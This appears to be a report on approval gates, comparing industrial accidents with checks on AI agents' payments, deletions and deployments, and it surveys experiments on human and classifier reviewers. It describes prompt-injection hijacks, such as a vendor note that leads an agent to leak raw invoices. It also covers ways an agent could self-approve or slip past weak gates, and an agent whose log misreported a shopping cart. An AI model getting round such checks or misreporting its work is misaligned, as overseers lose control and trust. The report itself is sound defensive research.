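He had flown 112 simulator runs since August, 65 of them in the final month, and nobody reported that he had ever unlocked the feather too early. The NTSB attributed the error mainly to workload. He had to recall three tasks within seconds, amid vibration and forces that the simulator did not reproduce and that he had last experienced 18 months earlier. He may also have been anxious about acting too late. If the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, a caution would appear, and at Mach 1.8 the crew would have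 to abort the flight. In simulator tests, the craft went from Mach 1.4 to Mach 1.5 in less than three seconds. The other pilot was also too busy to cross-check the speed.

The crew was to unlock the feather during the climb as a precaution, so that they would discover a jammed lock while they could still abort, rather than during re-entry, when they would need the feather. This precaution meant that the crew had to open the locks soon after the craft passed through the speeds at which opening them would destroy it.

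Virgin Galactic and the NTSB agreed on most of the facts but not on the cause. In its submission, the company named the copilot's early unlocking of the feather as the probable cause and the lack of an automatic mechanical inhibit as a contributing cause. The NTSB instead named Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error. Scaled had assumed in its hazard analysis that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time. The Federal Aviation Administration had waived its requirement to analyse human errors without establishing whether Scaled's other precautions were adequate.

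Virgin Galactic reported that it had since fitted a mechanical inhibit that prevents the crew from moving the locks during critical phases of flight. It also added an explicit warning to the checklist and required one pilot to challenge and the other to respond before anyone moves the lock handle. Only the inhibit will work if both pilots are overloaded. The spoken check adds a task to the few seconds in which the pilot had no time to look at the speed.

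### Matching the gate to the failure

The four accidents need different remedies. The table gives the likely effect of three kinds of gate, based on the facts the investigators established.

| Accident | Main failures | A clearer prompt | A second person | An interlock or hard block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 at Tyler | Missing interlock; overriding by habit | Too late to prevent the first exposure | Little help, since the screen showed an underdose | Would have prevented it, as on the Therac-20 |
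| Citigroup | Missing hard block; probably overriding by habit | Uncertain, since the trader approved a displayed total of $196 billion | Would probably have noticed the total | Would have stopped the whole basket |
| Hawaii | One false belief behind both steps | No help if the officer believed the threat was real | Would probably have prevented it | Hard to build, since software cannot tell whether a missile is coming |
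| SpaceShipTwo | Steps that were not independent; missing interlock | Little help during seconds of high workload | Uncertain, since the other pilot was also busy | Would have prevented it |

In three of the four accidents, a machine could have measured the condition that mattered: the position of a turntable, the value of a basket or the speed of a rocket plane. An automatic gate using that measurement would have worked even if nobody was paying attention. Hawaii is the exception, because whether the alert was correct depended on whether a missile was coming, and the alerting software had no information about that. When the system lacks the deciding fact, a second person can help only if they have a separate way of finding it out.

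Overriding by habit is the hardest of the four failures to prove afterwards. The operator in Tyler described it under oath, but at Citigroup it is inferred from how easily traders could dismiss the pop-ups. Physical evidence is stronger. On SpaceShipTwo, telemetry and cockpit video showed which handle the copilot moved and when, so there is little doubt that the two steps were not independent.

### Gates that worked

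Investigators rarely study gates that work. If a trader reads a warning, notices an extra zero and cancels, there is no loss and no regulator writes a report. The Citigroup case therefore shows that soft blocks can fail completely, but not how often they fail or how many errors the same blocks had caught on other days. It also doesn't show how many legitimate trades a stricter hard block would have delayed.

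A long record without accidents can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is. The cancer center in Tyler had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first serious accident. An FDA official noted that these machines had run for thousands of hours without one, because the faults appeared only when an operator acted within a very short interval. False missile alerts were also rare before Hawaii adopted its two-person rule, so a few years without another would be weak evidence that the rule works.

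People who trust a gate can overlook its failures. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL modified the machines and claimed that they were now at least 100,000 times safer. A woman later treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff considered her heating pad as a cause but did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, partly because of AECL's claim. They recognized the overdose only about a year later, after a second patient's accident.

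The Therac-20 is unusual because its interlock left evidence when it worked. Each tripped breaker meant that the interlock had kept a faulty beam from starting, but staff had treated the shutdowns as a nuisance ever since the center acquired the machine. Borger investigated them only after he heard about the deaths in Tyler.

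## How agents' payments, deletions and deployments are gated

People often approve prompts by habit, and an AI agent may be able to approve its own prompts. Payment companies, cloud providers and makers of coding agents have built gates to address both problems. Some are new, and others adapt checks that existed long before agents. Most use at least some of the same six steps.

### From request to execution

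Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices tries to pay a supplier $480. A complete gate works as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment in a tool call that gives the payee and the amount. No money moves yet.
2. A program classifies the request as one that can run immediately, one that needs approval or one that it must refuse.
3. If the payment needs approval, the program holds it.
4. A person or a second program approves or rejects it.
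5. Just before the payment runs, the program rechecks that the request matches the approval and that the relevant facts have not changed.
6. The payment service executes the request once, even if it arrives twice.

Binding ties an approval to the exact action, target and amount that the approver saw, so any change needs a new approval. Without it, the agent could get approval for $480 and then send $4,800. Programs commonly do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the request's details. Changing even one digit of the amount produces a different hash. The program stores the hash of the request that a manager approved, calculates the hash of the current request at the recheck, and refuses the payment if the two differ.

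Binding does not help if the request stays the same but the facts change. The manager might approve the payment on Monday and the supplier cancel the order on Wednesday. An expiry time limits how old an approval can be. Rechecking the facts, such as whether the invoice is still open, can catch a change sooner.

If the reply to an approved payment gets lost, the agent may send the request again. Many payment services therefore accept a unique identifier with each request. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the result of the first payment instead of making another. The gate should attach this identifier to the approval, because an agent that generates a new identifier for each attempt can pay twice.

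*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one way to build the hold. The workflow creates a token, sends it to a separate approval application and pauses. The application shows a reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, then returns the token with the reviewer's decision. If nobody answers in time, the workflow sends the request to someone else or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Ignoring a request therefore only delays the work, but approving one without reading it can still cause harm. Even a careful reviewer can approve a command that has effects they weren't shown.

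### Who supplies the second step

An approval can come from the agent itself, another program or a person. An approval from the agent adds no independent check. Terraform, a program that many companies use to set up and change their cloud systems, normally lists the changes it is about to make and waits for the user to type "yes". It doesn't wait for this confirmation if the command includes `-auto-approve`, which an agent can add if it can write the command.

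Any tool with a setting such as `confirm=true` has the same weakness, because one false belief can lead to both the command and the confirmation, as it did in Hawaii.

Another program can check facts that the agent may have wrong, such as whether an invoice exists. Its independence depends on where it gets its information. If it and the agent rely on the same forged invoice, both will accept it, which is a common-cause failure.

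A person may know something that neither program does, such as that the company has never dealt with this supplier. But the system must ensure that the answer comes from the person. In AWS's design, the approval application holds the credentials that restart the workflow, so an agent without them cannot approve its own request. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, leaves this check to the developer. It can pause before a chosen function and pass the function's name and details to the developer's application, which should then ask the user. If the application always returns "yes", the agent still pauses, but nobody is asked to approve the action.

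### Payments

Card payments had two steps long before AI agents existed. First, the bank that issued the card authorizes the payment, which reserves the money without moving it. The merchant then captures the payment, often when it ships the goods, and the money moves. The merchant can normally capture no more than the reserved amount, and an uncaptured authorization expires, often after about a week. If the customer cancels before the goods ship, the merchant can release the money instead of refunding it.

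This delay gives people time to discover a mistake, but neither step checks whether the customer wanted the goods. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, both steps still work as designed. The bank finds that the card has enough credit, and the shop ships the shoes and takes the money.

#### Tying a payment to its amount and payee

European law has required binding for many online payments since 2019, under a rule called dynamic linking. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. If a customer approves €50 for a bookshop and malicious software then substitutes another payee, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment.

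The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the rule applies to remote electronic payments. Exemptions include some small payments and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. In a question published by the EBA, someone noted that a batch may be too large for the payer to be aware of every payee. A company whose agent prepares 300 invoice payments would have this problem. The code would stop anyone from changing the list after approval, but not a payment to a wrong payee whom the agent had included from the start. Somebody would have to notice the name among 300 others, and they might not read the whole list, just as Citigroup's trader did not scroll through 711 warnings.

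The EU is replacing the law behind this rule. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, or the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

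#### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Dynamic linking assumes that a person is there to approve each payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. Version 0.2 added support for these purchases, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Google published that version alongside its donation of AP2 to the Alliance, which was announced on April 28, 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Alliance group that is developing payment specifications from AP2.

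AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* builds on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. The signature shows who approved each one and reveals any later change to it. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. Either type can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

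In the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. The payment mandate includes the hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can use it to pay for other goods. Both mandates expire after an hour. They also identify the agent's signing key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.

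The user then approves the mandates, perhaps with a fingerprint, on a "trusted surface" such as a digital wallet screen. AP2 requires this surface to run on ordinary code, with no language model handling the approval. The user doesn't need to stay after approving the mandates.

The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs an offer with that price. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for exactly this offer. Both contain the hash of the offer and link back to the limits the user approved. In the example, the agent signs both within 19 seconds of the user's mandates.

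The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. The provider checks the price against the $200 limit and issues a payment token for this purchase. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandates, checks the goods and the offer against the current cart, and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this offer. The processor and the shop then send signed receipts.

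The table gives the result if something in this purchase changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The price rises to $205 | The credential provider refuses, because the price exceeds the limit |
| The price falls to $189 after the agent has signed | The shop refuses, because the hash no longer matches; the agent can sign again for the new price |
| The agent picks a size 8 | The shop refuses, because the mandate does not list that item |
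| The agent tries to pay two hours later | The mandates have expired, so the user must approve new ones |
| The agent tries to buy a second pair with the same mandates | AP2 forbids it, but the companies that check the mandates do not have to refuse |

The last row is the weakest part of the design. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent. Yet the compulsory protection against a second purchase is on the agent's side. The agent must not submit another closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. AP2 suggests having ordinary code control the signing key and enforce this rule. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If nothing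 blocks the second mandate, two purchases of $199 would each pass the $200 limit and together cost the user $398. The exchange left a similar gap in 2018 when it capped each of Citigroup's orders but not their total.

For recurring purchases, the user can also set a total budget. Enforcing this budget requires a running total of payments, unlike enforcing the limit on a single payment.

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so the sneaker example writes $200 as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 20000 as dollars would raise the user's limit a hundredfold, and the signature would still be valid.

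The *AP2 Mandates Extension* (version of August 25, 2026) adds AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for communication between shops and agents. It requires the shop to compare the identifier, items and totals in the mandate with the current checkout. A checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither can switch to an ordinary checkout for that purchase, so an agent can't bypass the mandate check.

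None of these checks assesses whether the sneakers are worth buying. The user approved the limits before the agent found an offer, and a hijacked agent could still choose a bad deal within them. AP2 is meant to limit the loss from such a choice, in this case to $200, as long as something prevents the second purchase.

### Deletions

To delete a project on the website of GitHub, a code-hosting service, a person must type the project's name. The hospital trial suggests that this kind of re-entry confirmation can help a person notice the wrong target. It does little to check an agent, which can copy the name from the same plan that led to the deletion. GitHub's API doesn't require the name a second time, and repeating it would add no information because the command must already identify its target by name.

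Typing can still help if the system asks the user, rather than the agent, what to delete. An agent might propose deleting "orders-live", and the user, when asked which database to delete, might type "orders-test". The mismatch would block the deletion. If the user copied the name from the screen instead, the names would match and the deletion would go ahead.

#### Waiting before destroying a key

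Destroying an encryption key makes the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable, including any backups that use the same key. Amazon's key management service therefore waits 7 to 30 days before it destroys a key. The owner can set the length of the delay, and the default is 30 days.

The service also disables the key as soon as the wait begins. Any program that still needs the key starts to fail, which alerts its users while the owner can still restore the key, even if nobody has read a warning. This safeguard works less well for an archive that nobody opens for a year, because nothing fails during the wait.

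If nobody responds, a well-designed approval system blocks the action, but a system with a delay window destroys the key when the window ends. The delay therefore protects against inattention only if something makes the mistake visible in time to cancel the deletion.

#### Recoverable deletion

Some storage services keep deleted files. When versioning is on in Amazon's S3, an ordinary deletion adds a marker that hides the file, and removing the marker restores it. Permanently deleting an old version takes a different command and a separate permission. A company can give its agent permission for ordinary deletions only, so that mistaken ones can be undone.

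Someone with broader permissions can still remove the old versions. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores keys and passwords, has a stricter setting called purge protection. It keeps deleted items for 7 to 90 days, and even an administrator can't remove them sooner. This also prevents the owner from quickly erasing something that should be permanently deleted.

Both the delay and the recovery have to cover every route to the data, which Railway's delay at first did not.

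### Deployments

A deployment puts a new version of software into use or changes the systems that run it. Terraform can split a deployment into two commands. The first compares the current systems with the ones the company wants and saves a plan listing everything Terraform would create, change or destroy. After somebody reviews the plan, the second command applies exactly those changes.

If an agent saves a Terraform plan to enlarge a server, and a colleague uses Terraform to make another change before anyone applies the plan, Terraform will reject the plan as stale. Saved plans therefore combine binding with a recheck. They also protect against repetition, because applying a plan that changes something makes that plan stale.

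The recheck covers only Terraform's own record of the systems. If the colleague changes the server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the record stays the same and Terraform does not treat the plan as stale. Terraform also doesn't require different people to create and apply the plan, so an agent with the right credentials can do both.

A reviewer may overlook one deletion in a plan with 200 changes. But because the plan exists before any changes are made, a program can search it and block it if it would destroy a database, whether or not the reviewer notices.

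#### Reviewers and timers

GitHub lets a project require approval before each deployment to a protected environment, such as the one that customers use. The project's owners can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Another setting prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it. Without that setting, an agent using a developer's account might be able to both start and approve a deployment.

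GitHub also withholds the environment's passwords and other secrets from the deployment until a reviewer approves, so a deployment that skipped this approval would still lack the credentials it needed. But by default, administrators can bypass these protections.

A project can add a wait timer of up to 30 days before a deployment. The deployment then goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, as with the delay before destroying a key. The wait is useful if new information, such as error reports from a test version, may arrive in the meantime. If nobody looks at the reports, the timer only postpones the deployment.

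### Deciding which actions need approval

People soon stop reading approval requests if every action triggers one, so designers have to limit the requests without letting dangerous actions through. They have tried fixed rules, a language model's judgment and combinations of the two.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends fixed tiers much like those Waghmare and Sufi suggest. An action runs freely, runs with a notification to an operator, or waits for approval, depending on its risk and reversibility. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so they apply even if the agent ignores its instructions. AWS's guidance on critical decisions is stricter and calls for one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes.

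AWS also insists that fixed rules ultimately determine how risky a request is. An email that hijacks the agent could also cause a language model to classify the agent's request as harmless. A rule that sends every payment above $1,000 to two reviewers depends only on the amount, so persuasive text has no effect on the rule.

Reviewers can approve some routine actions in advance, but AWS recommends limiting each approval to a particular command or resource and making it revocable. Approving all future deletions at once would defeat the safeguard, just as taping down one button defeats the two-hand control on a press.

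Fixed rules work poorly for actions whose risk depends on context. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of deleting every ".tmp" file from a project. Such files are usually disposable, but whether deleting them is safe depends on how the project uses them.

#### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files, combines rules with a language model's judgment to decide which actions need the user's approval (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible and runs immediately, while uploading a file always is and needs approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because one button opens a menu and another places an order. The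 language model therefore examines each proposed click and judges whether it needs approval.

This limits the model's role to the uncertain cases. The model can't approve an upload, but it may mistake an order button for a harmless one. A developer can also mislabel an irreversible action as never irreversible, and then neither the model nor the user gets a chance to stop it.

#### Auto mode in Claude Code

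Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to prompt users to approve most commands by default. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default on August 14, 2026 for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps.

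Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), goes to the classifier.

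Auto mode suspends any rules users have set that allow every program in a particular language to run, because these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast and tends to block. If it flags an action, the second examines the same information with step-by-step reasoning, which clears many false alarms but also lets a few additional dangerous actions through. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

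The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. This makes the check less primed, in the sense used for hospital checks, although the classifier still starts from the agent's proposed action. But the classifier may also lack useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

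More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and deploying to live systems. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorized the action. Under its deliberately strict instructions, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) does not authorize deleting a whole group of them from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

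An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, which receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so anything in it would look authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request.

Auto mode adds a recheck for some actions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current status of the project's files. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

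When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The second limit catches an agent that alternates between blocked and permitted actions and so never reaches three in a row. If nobody is available to approve actions, the process stops.

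Some categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The user can still take the action by running the command personally or leaving auto mode. A hard denial works only if the classifier recognizes that the action belongs to the category.

In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did, but the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

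### Comparison with machine interlocks

The table applies the five properties of a reliable machine gate to the main software gates.

| Gate | Fixed order | Fresh input for each repetition | Independent inputs | Safe if something fails | Hard to hold open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | Yes | Yes, a new code per payment | Yes, if the agent cannot supply the code | Yes, no valid code means no payment | Mostly, with some exemptions |
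| AP2, user absent | Yes | Required of the agent; others may enforce it | User sets limits; several companies check them | Yes, a failed check means refusal | Yes, if the mandate expires soon |
| Typed name | Yes | Yes | No, if the agent can type it | Yes, a mismatch blocks deletion | No, a program can fill it in |
| Delay before destroying a key | Yes | Yes, for each key | Only if somebody else notices | No, silence leads to destruction | Yes, the minimum is 7 days |
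| Saved Terraform plan | Yes | Yes, applying changes makes the plan stale | No, one agent can create and apply it | Partly, it misses changes made by hand | No, a script can apply every plan |
| GitHub reviewer | Yes | Yes, for each deployment | Yes, if self-approval is off | Yes, no approval means no deployment | Partly, administrators can bypass it |
| Auto mode | Yes | Usually, it checks each action separately | Partly, a separate check without the agent's explanations | Returns to a person or stops after repeated blocks | No, users can switch modes |

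Every gate in the table requires its steps in a fixed order, which is easy to build in software. A fixed order helps prevent nail gun accidents because they tend to produce the two inputs in the wrong order. It is less useful for agents, because an agent that has made a mistake will usually still complete the steps in the right order. Independence matters more for agents, and these gates differ more in independence than in any other property.

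### The case for each design

#### Asking a person

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only users know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what an agent needs to know, and a better model cannot recover information the user never gave. They add that attackers may be able to fool a model that checks an agent the same way they fool the agent.

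Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code changed its default four months later, which weakens this argument, though its auto mode can still refer decisions to a person. Wang and colleagues accept that current approval prompts work badly and that people tire of them. Their case is strongest for rare decisions that depend on the user's intentions.

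#### Letting a program decide

Automated checks avoid the fatigue people develop when they must approve many actions. Anthropic built auto mode because frequent approval prompts led people to stop paying attention or turn the checks off. Fixed rules are also predictable for users, whereas a model can weigh context that the rule writers did not foresee.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt users frequently or to rely on automatic reviewers that users had little ability to inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

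#### Making the action undoable

The interface designer Aza Raskin argued for undo over warnings in a 2007 article, *Never Use a Warning When You Mean an Undo*. People who dismiss a warning by habit discover the mistake only afterwards. Raskin thought that warnings that are harder to dismiss, such as those that make people type something, would not solve this, because people concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to go ahead. Undo lets them act quickly and recover when they notice the mistake.

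The hospital trial suggests that he was too pessimistic about typing, but many errors remained even with re-entry. An undo function can help with those, and it also works for mistakes, which people often recognize only when they see the result.

Agents make undo harder to rely on because someone has to notice the error first, and an agent may take hundreds of further actions that depend on it before anyone looks. Undo also requires backups that the agent cannot delete, and undo cannot reverse a disclosure of information.

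#### Withholding the ability

An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if an email persuades it to try or a distracted user approves the deletion. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in containers, isolated environments that limit access to the rest of the computer. Users can also restrict the agent to a list of websites, and it needs approval to visit any other.

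Restricting an agent's access also limits what it can do. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Users who find the limits too tight may give the agent broad permissions to get a task finished. Temporary permissions reduce the need for this. With GitHub's deployment secrets and AP2's payment tokens, for example, the agent can prepare the whole task but receives the secret or token needed to complete it only after the required checks have passed.

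## Experiments on approving agent actions

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

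### One dangerous command per session

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
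| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, having a person review every command the classifier allowed would have stopped 6 of the remaining 116 dangerous commands, raising the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The two checks therefore tended to fail on the same commands, perhaps because those looked less dangerous. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

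Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. The decline looks like the habituation that Vance and colleagues measured in students choosing apps, but the evidence is weaker. Vance's team followed the same students for three weeks. Each of these testers saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also does not report randomizing the position of the command, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

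Fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the result. If all the testers had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Most approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, misunderstood the command or seen no reason to care.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they used an environment built for the study rather than their own code, and a bad command could not destroy anything they valued. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

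The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the classifier's 89% requires knowing what share of safe commands it blocks, which the comparison leaves out. The company that ran the study sells the product that performed best.

### Automated checks under attack

Outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On another set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

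Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With full access and no reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model carried out the attacker's instructions in 19.03% of attempts. Auto-review, the automated check in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reduced this to 5.83%, a drop of about 69%. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no gate, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Because auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, its result is mainly evidence about the models.

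### Harm that the prompt does not show

The testers could have seen the danger in the command itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would disclose the raw rows, which the user wanted to withhold. Binding the approval to the request would not help, because the agent would send the same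 file that the reviewer approved.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt with the exact details of the tool call;
- a log that added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time;
- the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a statement of what the action would do.

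For the invoices, the ledger records that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. It does not record whether the transfer breaks the user's rule, so the reviewer has to judge that.

Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
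|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed, so general caution could explain part of the improvement. It cannot be the main reason, because the ledger group approved 37 fewer harmful requests out of 120 than the short-prompt group did, but only 7 fewer legitimate ones.

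Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of linking the facts is less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment for task type, task length and trial order, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing bad approvals. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful volunteers could have produced the difference.

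Reviewers were probably faster with the ledger than with the log, by about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Both took at least twice as long as the short prompt. At 100 decisions a day, a reviewer would spend about 27 minutes on short prompts, 55 on the ledger and 64 on the log. A reviewer could spend that much time per decision on a few consequential actions, but not on every command a coding agent runs.

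The ledger did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may leave out too much of a long chain.

#### The software behind the statement

The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences. In real use, a program would have to produce these statements by recording each tool call and tracing which files came from which. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' program raised an alert on 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed seven, and lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless requests. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, compared with 69 when it had that memory.

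The same program can serve as an automatic gate that blocks actions that raise an alert and actions it cannot judge. Two small language models carried out harmful actions in 110 of 240 attacked runs without the gate and in 13 with it. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. But the gate depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some, it blocked so many uncertain cases that only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks were completed. Hossain and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them all.

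### Why the miss rates differ

Volunteers with a short prompt approved 55% of harmful requests, whereas the professional testers approved 86%. Half of the volunteers' requests were harmful, so they had frequent reason to refuse. The testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, in some cases after dozens of safe ones. The difference in approval rates therefore doesn't mean that volunteers are better reviewers.

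A reviewer who refuses as readily as the ledger group did would be hard to work with if harmful requests were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At the ledger group's rates, the reviewer would stop about 8 of them and refuse about 140 legitimate requests, or roughly 18 for every harmful one it stopped. Most people would probably learn to refuse less often and then miss more harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary the share of harmful requests.

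Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them, because the studies also differ in other ways. Reviewing was the volunteers' only task, while the testers were trying to get coding done. Many of the harmful requests the volunteers reviewed looked innocent, but the testers' commands were openly dangerous.

### Faster review and false confidence

A better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the action guard. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

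In the opening study, participants worked with the agent on three tasks at once and often missed small errors that spoiled the result. Ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes produced a wrong answer. One participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

The researchers then tested several ways of summarizing the agent's work. People found the most errors when the summary listed the task's requirements and marked each as met or not, and the fewest when it was a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

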